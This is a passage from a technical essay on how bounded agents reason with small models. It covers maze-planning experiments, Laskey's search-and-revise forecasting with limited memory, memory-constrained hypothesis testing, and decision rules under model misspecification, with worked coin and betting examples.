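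They then compared their approach with published experiments by Philip Fernbach and colleagues. When people predict an effect from a cause, they tend to ignore other causes that could also produce it, so their estimates are too low. When they reason backwards from an effect to its cause, they consider the alternatives, and take longer when there are more of them.

Icard and Goodman found that ignoring an alternative cause loses an average of 0.36 bits of information when predicting an effect. When reasoning from effect to cause, it loses 0.92 bits if the effect has a 5% chance of occurring spontaneously, and 1.74 bits if that chance is 1%. People therefore seem to neglect alternatives mainly where neglect does less damage. But when they measured the damage by expected utility, for a reasoner who guesses in proportion to the probabilities, neglect sometimes did more damage in prediction than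 in reasoning from effect to cause. This explanation of neglect therefore works better for people who want accurate beliefs than for people who have to act on a guess.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. Most earlier research on planning assumed that people represent the whole problem and save effort by examining only some sequences of moves. Ho and colleagues proposed that people also simplify the problem itself, as a chess player does by thinking about only one corner of the board.

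In one theory, a person considers only some of the causes and effects in a situation and plans as if there were no others. Someone rearranging a living room might consider what happens when they pull the coffee table and forget about the couch behind them. The value of this simplification is how well the plan works in the real room, couch included, minus a penalty for each cause and effect considered.

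Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a computer screen. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot to a goal through 12 mazes, and every maze contained seven blue obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers had calculated which obstacles an ideal simplifier would include, given the effort of including them.

Participants were generally more aware of the obstacles that the theory would include. The researchers split the 84 obstacles by whether the theory would include them, and again by whether average awareness of them was high or low. The two splits matched with an effect size of 0.52, which is large by the usual convention. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.133 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's prediction. The increase was 0.115 when the obstacles disappeared before participants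 began to move, which forced them to plan the whole route first.

To test whether people simply remember whatever lay near their path, Ho and colleagues designed new mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for finding it, for example because they blocked a tempting alternative. They asked 78 people to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed. The theory predicted how often people were right and how confident they were. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined the theory with ten other explanations, including closeness to the path and various methods of search. Removing the theory from the model worsened the fit more than removing any other explanation.

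People can leave out much of a problem, and in these mazes they mostly left out the right things. The experiments do not show how they chose what to leave out, a question Ho and colleagues set aside. Seven obstacles have 128 subsets, and finding the best one by direct calculation would mean making a plan for each subset and testing it in the full maze. That is far more work than solving the maze with all seven obstacles. People must be using a method that takes less work, perhaps a quick look along the obvious route for whatever is in the way.

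The mazes were also easier than most decisions in that every obstacle was visible. Participants had to ignore some of what they saw, but never had to think of something that wasn't on the screen. R1 overlooked a consequence of facts it already knew, and the omelette-maker forgot a guest who wasn't in the kitchen. Success in the mazes is weak evidence that people would avoid such mistakes.

Such experiments also can't justify relying on a small model. Ho and colleagues could tell which simplifications were good because they had the complete maze, which served as the grand world, and could test every plan in it. A person deciding whether their own small world is adequate has no complete model to test it against. Knowing that people often simplify well doesn't tell them whether they have done so this time, though they can at least check how well their own simplifications have worked in similar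 situations.

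## Searching among models with limited memory

An agent that makes many forecasts can learn from its record which models to trust. Laskey built her theory of small worlds on this idea. Her agent forecasts a series of events, learns after each one whether it occurred, and can work with only two models at a time. She asked whether its forecasts would eventually match those of a larger model that the agent would prefer but cannot compute.

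### The model the agent would rather use

Laskey defines a model as any rule that turns what the agent already knows into a probability for the next event. The larger model is a mixture model, which averages the forecasts of all the models the agent could consider, weighting each model by its probability. The farmer who gave each of her two forecasts of rain a weight of one half was using a very small mixture.

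Each model's weight starts as its prior probability. After each event, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the model assigned to that event, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. A model's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it has assigned to everything observed so far, so its weight is always proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood.

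Suppose an agent is forecasting the tosses of a bent coin. It has three models, which give heads probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and it considers them equally probable. Seven of the first ten tosses land heads.

| Model's probability of heads | Likelihood | Weight after ten tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3^7 × 0.7^3 = 0.000075 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5^10 = 0.000977 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.7^7 × 0.3^3 = 0.002224 | 0.68 |

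The mixture's forecast for the next toss is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.7, or about 0.63.

An agent can easily track three models, but realistic problems have far more. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, count the possible diagrams of which variables cause which. There are 25 for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five. An agent reasoning about a few dozen variables could not update a weight for every diagram.

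The mixture is too large to compute, but it is much smaller than a grand world. It covers only the events the agent forecasts, and it requires a list of models with a prior for each rather than an opinion about everything.

Laskey's agent only has to accept the mixture as a standard. It need not already believe the mixture's forecasts or think that any single model is true. The justification for a small model therefore does not depend on grand-world beliefs, which real agents probably lack.

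The mixture is a good standard if one of its models gives the true probabilities. Laskey proves that in this case the mixture's forecasts converge with probability 1 to that model's forecasts, even though the agent never finds out for certain which model is correct.

### Search and revise

Laskey calls her procedure SR, for "search and revise". It repeats four steps:

1. The agent forecasts the next event using its current model.
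2. Before seeing the event, it draws an alternative model at random. The chance of drawing each model may depend on anything the agent has learned so far.
3. After the event, it multiplies each of the two models' priors by that model's likelihood for all the data so far.
4. It keeps the model with the higher product. If the products are equal, it keeps the current model.

The agent only has to find out which of two products is larger. It doesn't have to add up the products for all the models, which is the part of the mixture calculation it cannot do.

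Suppose the agent's current model of the coin is 0.5 when the seventh head comes up on the tenth toss. The priors are equal, so only the likelihoods matter. If the agent has drawn 0.3 as the alternative, it compares 0.000977 with 0.000075 and keeps 0.5. If it has drawn 0.7, it compares 0.000977 with 0.002224 and switches, so its next forecast is 0.70, while the mixture's is 0.63.

If only six of the ten tosses had landed heads, 0.5 would still have been slightly ahead of 0.7. One more head therefore moves the SR agent's forecast from 0.50 to 0.70, while the mixture's forecast moves only from 0.57 to 0.63. An SR agent ignores evidence against its model until a rival overtakes it, and then changes its forecasts abruptly.

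Laskey thought SR reproduced two features of scientific reasoning. One is belief persistence, the tendency to keep a hypothesis despite evidence against it. The other is the paradigm shift, the sudden replacement of one theory by a very different one, which Thomas Kuhn described in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). She did not claim that SR was the best possible procedure or that it described human psychology accurately.

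To get this pattern, Laskey supposes that similar models make similar forecasts, and that the agent mostly draws alternatives close to its current model. Most changes are then small refinements. If the current theory is wrong, events that are improbable under it keep happening. Eventually the agent draws a distant model that accounts for these anomalies and predicts other events about as well, and it switches to that model. It then refines the new theory by trying models close to it. A hypothesis invented just to fit the anomalies is usually rejected, because its prior is low.

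### Why the forecasts converge

Laskey's main result, Theorem 3, makes these assumptions:

- The agent has finitely many models, each with a prior above zero.
- One of them is correct.
- The agent computes the likelihoods exactly, using all past data.
- The search draws every model infinitely often.

The agent's current model and the correct model each give a probability to whatever happens next. Under these assumptions, the ratio of the first probability to the second converges to 1 with probability 1.

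Corollary 4 removes the reference to an unknown correct model. Under the mixture's own probabilities, the chance that the current model's forecast differs from the mixture's by more than a given amount, however small, shrinks towards zero.

The proof tracks the ratio of a rival model's likelihood to the correct model's. Suppose the correct model gives heads a probability of 0.7 and the rival gives it 0.5. Heads multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. Since heads has a probability of 0.7, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5/0.3 = 1, so the ratio neither rises nor falls on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and a standard theorem shows that a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a limit with probability 1.

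If the limit is above zero, the multipliers must approach 1, so the rival ends up giving almost the same probability as the correct model to whatever happens. If the rival's forecasts stay different, the ratio must fall to zero. The coin models' ratio falls to zero because every toss multiplies it by either 0.71 or 1.67.

The models' weights therefore converge as well. With finitely many models, there comes a time after which those with the highest limiting weight always have higher weights than the rest. Once the search then draws one of these top models, the agent adopts it and never returns to a model outside the group. The top models all have limiting weights above zero, so their forecasts come to agree with the correct model's. With infinitely many models, there might never be such a time, so the argument fails. Laskey's introduction mentions infinitely many models, but she proves the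 theorem only for finitely many.

### How long convergence takes

Theorem 3 sets no time limit, and Laskey acknowledges that real forecasters cannot wait for ever. The theorem also places only a very weak condition on the search, which is that the agent must draw the correct model infinitely often. Suppose the chance of drawing it on trial t is 1/t, independently of earlier draws. The agent will then meet the condition, but will draw the correct model only about seven times between the thousandth trial and the millionth. If the chance were 1/t², the agent would eventually stop drawing the correct model and the theorem would not apply.

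Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove a limit on the total error a forecaster can make over an endless sequence, again assuming that one model is correct. They square the difference between the forecast and the true probability of each outcome, and add up the squares. Forecasting 0.5 for a coin toss when the true probability of heads is 0.7 adds 0.2² for heads and 0.2² for tails, or 0.08, to the total.

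If the correct model has prior w, the mixture's expected total error is at most ln(1/w), a result that goes back to Ray Solomonoff. Poland and Hutter prove a limit of 21/w for a forecaster that always uses the single model with the highest product of prior and likelihood.

| Number of equally probable models | Limit for the mixture | Limit for the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 63 |
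| 1,000 | 6.9 | 21,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 21,000,000 |

The total error from using a single model is often much lower than the limit. Suppose the only coin models are 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.7 is correct. An agent that starts with 0.5 and compares the two after every toss will use the wrong model for about a dozen forecasts on average, however long the sequence. Its total error is about 1, compared with a limit of 42.

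But predicting with one model at a time can go very badly, as an example adapted from Poland and Hutter shows. An agent has 1,000 equally probable models of a series of coin tosses. One correctly predicts heads every time. Each of the others predicts heads until a certain toss and tails from then on, and the switch comes at a different toss in each, from the first to the 999th. The models that have not yet failed are always tied, so an unlucky agent could keep choosing the one that predicts tails next and be wrong 999 times in a row.

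The mixture avoids this because only one of the surviving models predicts tails on any given toss. The mixture therefore gives tails a probability of 1/1,000 on the first toss and 1/501 on the 500th. The probability becomes large only near the end, when few models are left. In such cases, an agent that uses one model at a time loses most of the benefit of considering the others.

An SR agent can do worse than Poland and Hutter's single-model forecaster, which always finds the best model immediately. If an SR agent draws from a million models with equal probability, it needs a million draws on average to reach any particular one. Laskey therefore thought that good short-term forecasts depend on using the current model's failures to help choose which model to try next. Laskey's companion paper, *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning* (1992), develops a test for this purpose.

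### An agent that forgets

SR requires a lot of memory. In the coin example, the agent can compare any of the models using only the number of tosses and the number of heads. But suppose it draws a model in which the coin lands heads more often in humid weather. To calculate this model's likelihood, the agent needs the humidity at every past toss, which it had no reason to record. It also has to compute the model's forecast for each of those tosses.

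Laskey doubted that one agent could do this but suggested that a group could, if each member had a model and tracked its likelihood. The SR agent would then be someone who has a current adviser, interviews one other adviser after each event, and switches to the better of the two.

*Episodic memory for continual model learning* (2017) considers a learner that retains only a summary of what its current model has learned. To judge an alternative model, the learner generates fake data from the current model's predictions and checks how well the alternative fits them. This approach is weak because the fake data can contain only patterns the current model represents. A model that leaves out humidity will generate tosses unrelated to humidity, so a model that includes humidity will never look better.

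Laskey's own solution is SRF, for "search and revise with forgetting". The agent keeps the same alternative for a trial period of k events and compares it with the current model using only the data from that period. At the end, it keeps the model with the higher product of prior and likelihood, draws a new alternative and starts another trial. Laskey assumes that the process generating the events does not change over time, so their order doesn't matter. Otherwise, the agent might drop the correct model for one that predicts well only for a while.

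SRF never settles on a model, even in a stable world. Suppose 0.7 is correct and is the current model, and the agent tests it against 0.5. In a trial of one toss, the agent switches if the coin lands tails. In a trial of 20 tosses, it switches if there are 12 heads or fewer, and in a trial of 100, if there are 60 or fewer. These results are always possible, and the agent doesn't remember how well 0.7 did in earlier trials.

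The table below assumes that 0.5 and 0.7 are the only models, and that the agent starts with 0.5.

| Tosses in each trial | Chance of wrongly replacing 0.7 with 0.5 | Expected forecasts from the wrong model in the first 100 tosses | The same in the first 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 31 | 301 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 38 | 243 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 100 | 119 |

Longer trials make mistakes rarer, but they also make the agent keep a bad model for longer. An agent that will make only 100 forecasts does best with the shortest trials in the table, while one that will make 1,000 does best with the longest.

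The agent therefore has to decide how long the trials should be. *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds* (Laskey and Lehner, 1994) treats all building and revising of small models as a decision problem, one level above the decisions that the models serve. The standard axioms offer little help with this problem. *Towards a theory of small worlds* (Lehner and Laskey, 1993) points out that the axioms imply that an agent is coherent about everything, and such an agent would have no small models to manage.

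Laskey suggested starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them, and conjectured that a suitable schedule would make the forecasts converge. This is easy to confirm for the coin models. When 0.7 is correct, the chance that 0.5 wins a trial of k tosses is at most 0.979^k. If the nth trial lasts about 95 × ln n tosses (about 220 in the tenth trial and 660 in the thousandth), this chance is below 1/n². The expected number of wrong replacements from the second trial onwards is then less than one, even if the trials continue for ever, so the agent will eventually adopt 0.7 and keep it.

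### What a fixed memory can achieve

Lengthening the trials requires more memory, because the agent has to count to larger and larger numbers. If its memory has a fixed size, no procedure can avoid permanent errors. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) reviews the line of research on this problem that Thomas Cover and Martin Hellman started in the late 1960s.

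Suppose an agent must decide between two hypotheses about a coin, and its memory can be in only S different states. It follows a fixed rule for moving between states after each toss, though the rule can include random choices. Hellman and Cover proved that, for whichever hypothesis gives it more trouble, its long-run chance of being wrong is at least

1 / (1 + γ^((S−1)/2))

Here γ measures how informative single tosses can be. Heads is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as probable under 0.7 as under 0.5, and tails is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times as probable under 0.5 as under 0.7. γ is the product of these two ratios, 2.33. The lowest possible error is about 0.40 with two states, 0.30 with three and 0.02 with ten. The proof shows that the odds between the hypotheses can change by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next, so across S states they can differ by a factor of at most γ^(S−1).

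Hellman and Cover also described a machine that can come arbitrarily close to this minimum. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calls it a "saturable counter". It moves up one state after heads and down one after tails. In the two end states, which represent the most confidence, it usually stays put after a toss that counts against its conclusion and moves back only occasionally, at random. With ten states, its error rate can be as low as about 2%. SRF with 100-toss trials has about the same error rate but needs about 10,000 states, because it has to store the current model, the number of tosses so far and the number of heads.

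The counter does so well partly because it is slow to leave an end state. Reaching one usually takes a run of favourable evidence, so being there is a reason for confidence, even though the machine keeps no record of the individual tosses. SRF makes no use of such information. It treats a model that has won a hundred trials the same in the next one as a model the agent has just adopted.

Suppose we change SRF so that, in 20-toss trials, the agent switches models only if the data are at least ten times as probable under the alternative. The chance of wrongly replacing 0.7 with 0.5 falls from 0.23 to 0.017. An agent with the wrong model takes longer to correct it, 48 tosses on average instead of 26, but in the long run it uses the wrong model only about 4% of the time, down from 23%. Some belief persistence is therefore a clear advantage for an agent that forgets its evidence, whereas Laskey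 presented it as something that SR happens to reproduce.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Bramley and colleagues review experiments in which participants worked out which parts of a system affected which others by switching parts on and off. Participants' judgements changed less often than an ideal Bayesian's, and when they did change, they fitted the latest evidence better than earlier evidence. Bramley and colleagues propose that people keep one causal model, reconsider its links one at a time in light of recent evidence, and forget that evidence once they have changed the model. The model then serves as a rough record of the forgotten evidence.

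Across three experiments, this account fitted people's judgements best overall. Individuals varied widely, though, and a simpler rule did nearly as well for many of them. Under that rule, people draw a link from whatever they switched on to whatever came on afterwards. A learner that changes one link at a time and accepts only improvements can get stuck with a model that is better than all its close neighbours but worse than a distant one. Laskey's requirement that the search keep drawing every model prevents this in SR.

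Some problems are much harder than coins for a learner with limited memory. In one, the learner must find a secret string of d binary digits. For each example, it sees a random string and is told whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. With enough memory, the learner can store roughly d examples and solve them as a set of equations. Ran Raz proved that a learner with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) examples, however it searches among models. If d is 1,000, a learner with less than 40,000 bits (five kilobytes) needs over a trillion examples instead of about a thousand.

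### Convergence by the agent's own lights

Corollary 4 uses the mixture's own probabilities. It gives an agent that already trusts the mixture a good reason to trust SR in the long run, but doesn't justify trusting the mixture in the first place. If none of the models is correct, SR may still settle on the model with the best record, and that model could be poor.

Gordon Belot argues that this problem affects Bayesian forecasting in general. A weather forecaster is calibrated, in a weak sense, if its average forecast matches the frequency of snow in the long run, both on days when it considers snow at least 50% likely and on the remaining days. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated. But every forecaster is miscalibrated on some sequences of weather, such as one in which it snows exactly on the days when the forecaster puts the chance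 below 50%.

*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) proves that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. This can be illustrated by a game in which two players take turns adding days to a weather record, and one of them wants the forecaster to fail. Whatever the other player does, this player can keep adding days that contradict the forecasts until the average error on one of the two kinds of day is at least 0.25, and can do so again on every later turn. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) concludes that convergence theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they show that it requires a kind of arrogance.

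A topologically typical sequence need not be a likely one, and real weather doesn't depend on the forecast. Belot accepts that the result need not trouble a practical statistician. He is arguing against the idea that rationality requires people to be certain of success.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that Bayesians can avoid this certainty if, like Savage, they do not require countable additivity, the rule that probabilities add up over infinite sequences of events. But the martingale theorem in Laskey's proof relies on this rule, so an agent that does without it also loses the general guarantee that SR will converge.

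Computer scientists have found guarantees that don't depend on any model being correct. In the "experts problem", an agent follows one of n advisers each day, then learns the loss, between 0 and 1, that each adviser's advice would have led to. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best adviser in hindsight. An agent that keeps a weight for every adviser can limit its regret over T days to roughly √(T log n) for any sequence of losses, so its average regret per day shrinks towards zero as T grows.

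*Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022) studied the case where the agent cannot keep a record of every adviser. Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space*, then showed that average regret can still shrink to zero when memory grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of advisers, provided that events do not depend on the agent's choices. Their agent keeps a small pool of advisers and regularly adds new ones at random, so it has to decide whom to drop.

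An agent that always drops the adviser with the worst average can lose its best adviser. Suppose the best adviser is always good, while newcomers are excellent a third of the time and poor otherwise. A newcomer who arrives during an excellent period will push out the best adviser, who may not return for a long time. Peng and Zhang's agent drops an adviser only if someone who joined earlier has done at least nearly as well since the newer one arrived. Like the stubborn version of SRF, this rule favors advisers who have served longer.

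An agent needs memory proportional to n to identify the best adviser, even approximately, but it can forecast almost as well as that adviser with much less. This is encouraging for Laskey's approach, which also aims to forecast well rather than to find the true model. The agent needs more memory if the world can respond to it. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* that when an opponent can see which advisers the agent followed in the past, a memory of roughly √n is necessary and sufficient for average regret to vanish. Peng and Zhang show that the memory must grow in proportion to n if the opponent can also see the agent's past random choices.

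### From forecasts to choices

Laskey's theorems concern forecasts, but a bounded agent also has to act. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket after seven heads in ten tosses. The ticket costs 66 cents and pays a dollar if the next toss lands heads. The agent should buy it if it uses SR's forecast of 0.70, but not if it uses the mixture's 0.63. As the two forecasts converge, they lead to different choices only when the options are almost equally good. Poland and Hutter also show that their limits on forecasting errors imply limits on losses from decisions, whatever the losses are.

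These results assume that the agent observes every event regardless of what it does, which is often false. If the omelette-maker's current model implies that most eggs from a certain shop are rotten, he will throw them away without cracking them. He will then never collect the evidence that would change his mind, however many alternative models he considers.

Cover studied a simple version of this problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two coins and wants as many heads as possible. He showed that a player with only two memory states and an external clock can achieve the better coin's proportion of heads in the long run. The player alternates between periods of testing both coins and periods of tossing only the one that did better in the last test. Similarly, the omelette-maker would occasionally have to break one of the suspect eggs into a saucer to see whether it was good.

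## Deciding when every available model is wrong

Laskey's convergence theorems assume that one of the agent's models gives the true probabilities. Often none of them does, which statisticians call misspecification. Laskey closed her paper by asking where SR, which keeps the better of two models after each event, would end up in that case.

Her answer uses the logarithmic score. After each event, a model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its total score is therefore the logarithm of its likelihood. The priors matter less as data accumulate. If each model's average score approaches a limit, SR settles on the model with the highest limit.

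### The nearest model

The statistician Robert Berk proved a more general result in 1966, which *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) cites as its starting point for dealing with misspecification. Under certain technical conditions, Bayesian updating concentrates on the model nearest to the truth. The measure of distance is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an event has a true probability of p and a model gives it q, the distance is

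D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It equals the true probability's average logarithmic score minus the model's, so the nearest model has the highest average score. An agent that could compute the whole mixture would therefore usually end up using the same wrong model as an SR agent.

### A better forecaster can be a worse adviser

The nearest model may still lead to a bad decision. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 on each trial, and the agent has two models. Model A always assigns it a probability of 0.5, and model B always assigns it 0.99. The agent is offered a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and costs 3 if it does not, so the bet is worth taking when the probability is above 0.75.

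| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Average logarithmic score | −0.69 | −0.93 |
| Distance from the truth | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Expected value of the bet, according to the model | −1.00 | +0.96 |
| Advice | Refuse | Accept |
| Actual average result of following the advice | 0 | +0.20 |

A is the better forecaster by the logarithmic score, but an agent that follows A turns down a bet worth 0.2. More data make this worse because they favor A. If the event happens in 16 of the first 20 trials, A's likelihood is 112 times B's. With equal priors, the mixture then gives the event a probability of about 0.504, and further evidence will bring it closer to 0.5.

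B loses because the logarithmic score heavily penalises overconfidence. B scores ln 0.01, or −4.6, whenever the event doesn't happen. The decision to bet, however, depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.75. Other bets would favour A. For example, a bet that wins 1 if the event happens and loses 9 if it doesn't is worth taking only when the probability is above 0.9. B would accept this bet and lose 1 on average, while A would refuse it.

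The quadratic score reverses the ranking. It penalises a forecast by the square of its difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A's average penalty is 0.25 and B's is about 0.20. Both scores are "proper", meaning that the true probability always gets the best average score. Both would therefore rank a correct model first if the agent had one, but they can rank wrong models differently.

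An agent that knows what decisions it will face can choose a score to match them. Suppose it will be offered one-dollar tickets on the event at prices spread evenly between zero and one dollar. If it uses A, it will refuse good tickets priced between 50 and 80 cents, which costs 0.3²/2, or 4.5 cents per offer on average. With B, it will buy bad tickets priced between 80 and 99 cents, which costs 0.19²/2, or 1.8 cents. These losses are proportional to the squared errors, so the quadratic score suits this agent. An agent that will only see the original bet should record how much it would have earned by following each model. Laskey planned to study a version of SR that converges on the best model under scores other than the logarithmic one.

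An agent's beliefs are less predictable when its own choices affect what it observes. *Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling, a popular method in which an agent draws a model at random according to its current weights and acts as if that model were true. In a problem with two slot machines and misspecified models, the agent's beliefs may settle on the correct model of those available, settle on an incorrect one, or remain divided forever.

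### When updating misses the nearest model

Berk's result depends on its technical conditions, and Bayesian updating can fail to find the nearest model even in a simple problem. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrated this with simulated data in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. A learner sees pairs of numbers, x and y, and must predict y from x. A computer generates each pair by simulating a fair coin toss. After heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise that averages zero. After tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero.

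In one version, the learner's models range from flat lines to polynomials of degree 50. In every model, the noise has the same spread for all x, which is false because half the points have no noise. But the models include a flat line at zero, which is the closest of them to the truth and predicts y best. The prior also gives flat lines substantial weight.

With 100 data points, ordinary Bayesian updating produced a curve that bent to follow the noise and predicted badly. Grünwald and van Ommen found similar results when they replaced the polynomials with many independent variables. In that case, the learner moved to increasingly complex models as it received more data. The noiseless points caused the bad predictions, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. When the learner used only the noisy points, for which its assumption about noise was correct, it predicted very well.

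Averaging explains this. The complex curves all pass close to zero at x = 0, where half the data lie, but they disagree elsewhere. Their averaged forecast is therefore narrow near x = 0 and wider further away, which matches the real pattern of noise better than any single model does. As a result, the mixture earns a better logarithmic score than the nearest model, even though it predicts y less accurately. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that ordinary updating is fine for someone who cares about the logarithmic score, but not for someone who wants to predict y.

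Their remedy is to learn more slowly by raising each likelihood to a power called the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate by predicting each data point from the earlier ones. It predicts with single models drawn at random from the learner's current beliefs, so it doesn't reward models that do well only when averaged together.

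SafeBayes set a rate of about 0.4 for the 100 points and predicted well. Across the experiments, it was hardly worse than ordinary updating when the models were correct and much better when they were wrong. Choosing the rate by Bayesian updating did not solve the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say others still need to study whether similar failures occur with real data.

Slower learning doesn't help in the betting example. With a learning rate of 0.4, A's advantage after 20 trials falls from 112 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The agent then gives the event a probability of 0.56 and still refuses the bet. With more data, it will still converge on A, but more slowly.

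### Building doubt into the decision rule

An agent can also allow for misspecification when it chooses. The most developed proposal comes from Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. Their agent has a set Q of "structured models", which it has some scientific or practical reason to take seriously, such as the climate models available to a government. It fears that none of them is correct, so it also considers every other possible set of probabilities. In the version that is easiest to compute, the value of an act f is

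V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

The term E_p[u(f)] is the act's expected utility if the true probabilities are p. R(p‖q) is the relative entropy between p and a structured model q, so the inner minimum is the distance from p to the nearest structured model. The positive number λ determines how heavily the agent penalises that distance. The agent judges each act by the p with the lowest sum of expected utility and penalty. This p gives the act low expected utility without being too far from the nearest structured model.

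If λ is extremely large, only the structured models matter, and the agent judges each act by its lowest expected utility across those models. This is the maxmin rule, which goes back to Wald. As λ approaches zero, the agent judges each act by its worst outcome that is possible under the models.

The agent does not have to search through every p, because the formula is equivalent to

V(f) = min over q in Q of { −λ ln E_q[e^(−u(f)/λ)] }

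This takes one calculation for each structured model. Suppose the omelette-maker uses λ = 10 and has two models, in which the probability of a good egg is 0.9 and 0.88. The second model gives the lower value for the bowl, −10 × ln(0.88 × e^(−1) + 0.12 × e^0), or 8.13.

| Act | Expected utility if the probability is 0.9 | Expected utility if it is 0.88 | Value with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 9.00 | 8.80 | 8.13 |
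| Break into saucer | 8.80 | 8.76 | 8.74 |

The bowl has the higher expected utility under both models, but the man uses the saucer. The p that determines the bowl's value gives a good egg a probability of only 0.73. Under this p, the bowl's expected utility is 7.30, and the penalty for distance adds 0.83. The saucer's value falls much less because its results depend less on whether the egg is good. With λ = 1,000, he would choose the bowl.

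Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the general form of the rule from two rankings of acts. In the first, the agent's mental ranking, one act is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every structured model, after allowing for error in that model. This leaves many pairs unranked. Because the agent still has to choose, it follows a second, complete ranking that agrees with the first wherever possible and otherwise prefers a certain result to an uncertain act.

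The theory has to give up the independence axiom, which says that mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportions, should not change the preference between them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if an agent's mental ranking satisfies this axiom, the agent trusts its models completely and worries only about which of them is right. Even a moderately weakened version of the axiom has this effect.

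With only one structured model, the rule gives the same choices as maximising the expected value of −e^(−u/λ), which is ordinary expected utility with extra aversion to risk. An observer may therefore not be able to tell whether a person doubts their model or just dislikes risk. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) uses a formula of the same type for agents with limited computing power. The formula's parameter represents a limited search for good options when it has one sign, and caution about the environment when it has the other. Ordinary expected utility and the worst case are both limits of the formula.

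The rule is convenient for a bounded agent, but it protects against only some errors. In the betting example, the bet is worth −1 under A, so an agent following the rule also refuses it, whatever the value of λ. More caution can't correct a model that is already too pessimistic. The rule also takes the utilities in the table as given and leaves out states that every structured model rules out, so the omelette-maker would still overlook his breakfast guest at any value of λ. The axioms don't determine λ, which expresses how much the agent fears misspecification.

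### Different kinds of doubt

Judging acts by the least favourable model is very cautious, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider an agent that gives each structured model a weight. The weight is the probability that the model is the nearest to the truth. It cannot be the probability that the model is true, since the agent thinks all of the models may be false. The agent must choose a measure of distance before it can assign weights, because different measures can favour different models. In the betting example, A is nearest by relative entropy but B is nearest by squared error.

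This version has two penalties, one with parameter λ for errors in each model and another with parameter ξ for errors in the weights. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves that the two penalties reduce to one exactly when λ and ξ are equal. The agent can then average its models into a single forecast and apply the one-model formula. If the omelette-maker gives his two models equal weight, his averaged forecast is 0.89, and he values the bowl at 8.27 and the saucer at 8.76.

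If the parameters differ, no single forecast and penalty can reproduce the agent's choices. Hashidate gives the example of an investor with two forecasts that agree on the chance of a normal year but disagree about booms and crashes. Suppose both give a normal year a probability of 0.5. The first gives a boom 0.45 and a crash 0.05, and the second reverses these numbers. If the investor weights them equally, their disagreement adds nothing to the variance of an investment that pays only in a normal year, but it accounts for 32% of the variance of an investment that gains in a boom and loses the same amount in a crash. Doubt about the weights therefore affects the boom-and-crash investment more, and the investor has to keep the two forecasts separate.

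An agent's distrust can also change with experience. In Lanzani (2025), *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, an agent worries less about a model that has explained past observations well. In the long run, it may act like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, keep a fixed degree of caution, or use the maxmin rule, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied. It may also go through cycles of behaviour, which Lanzani uses to study monetary policy. The agent can therefore base λ on how well the model has explained past observations, though success in familiar conditions may be weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

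*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) separates an agent's distrust of each model from its pessimism about which model to use. It proves that increasing either one makes the agent less willing to choose an uncertain act over a certain result.

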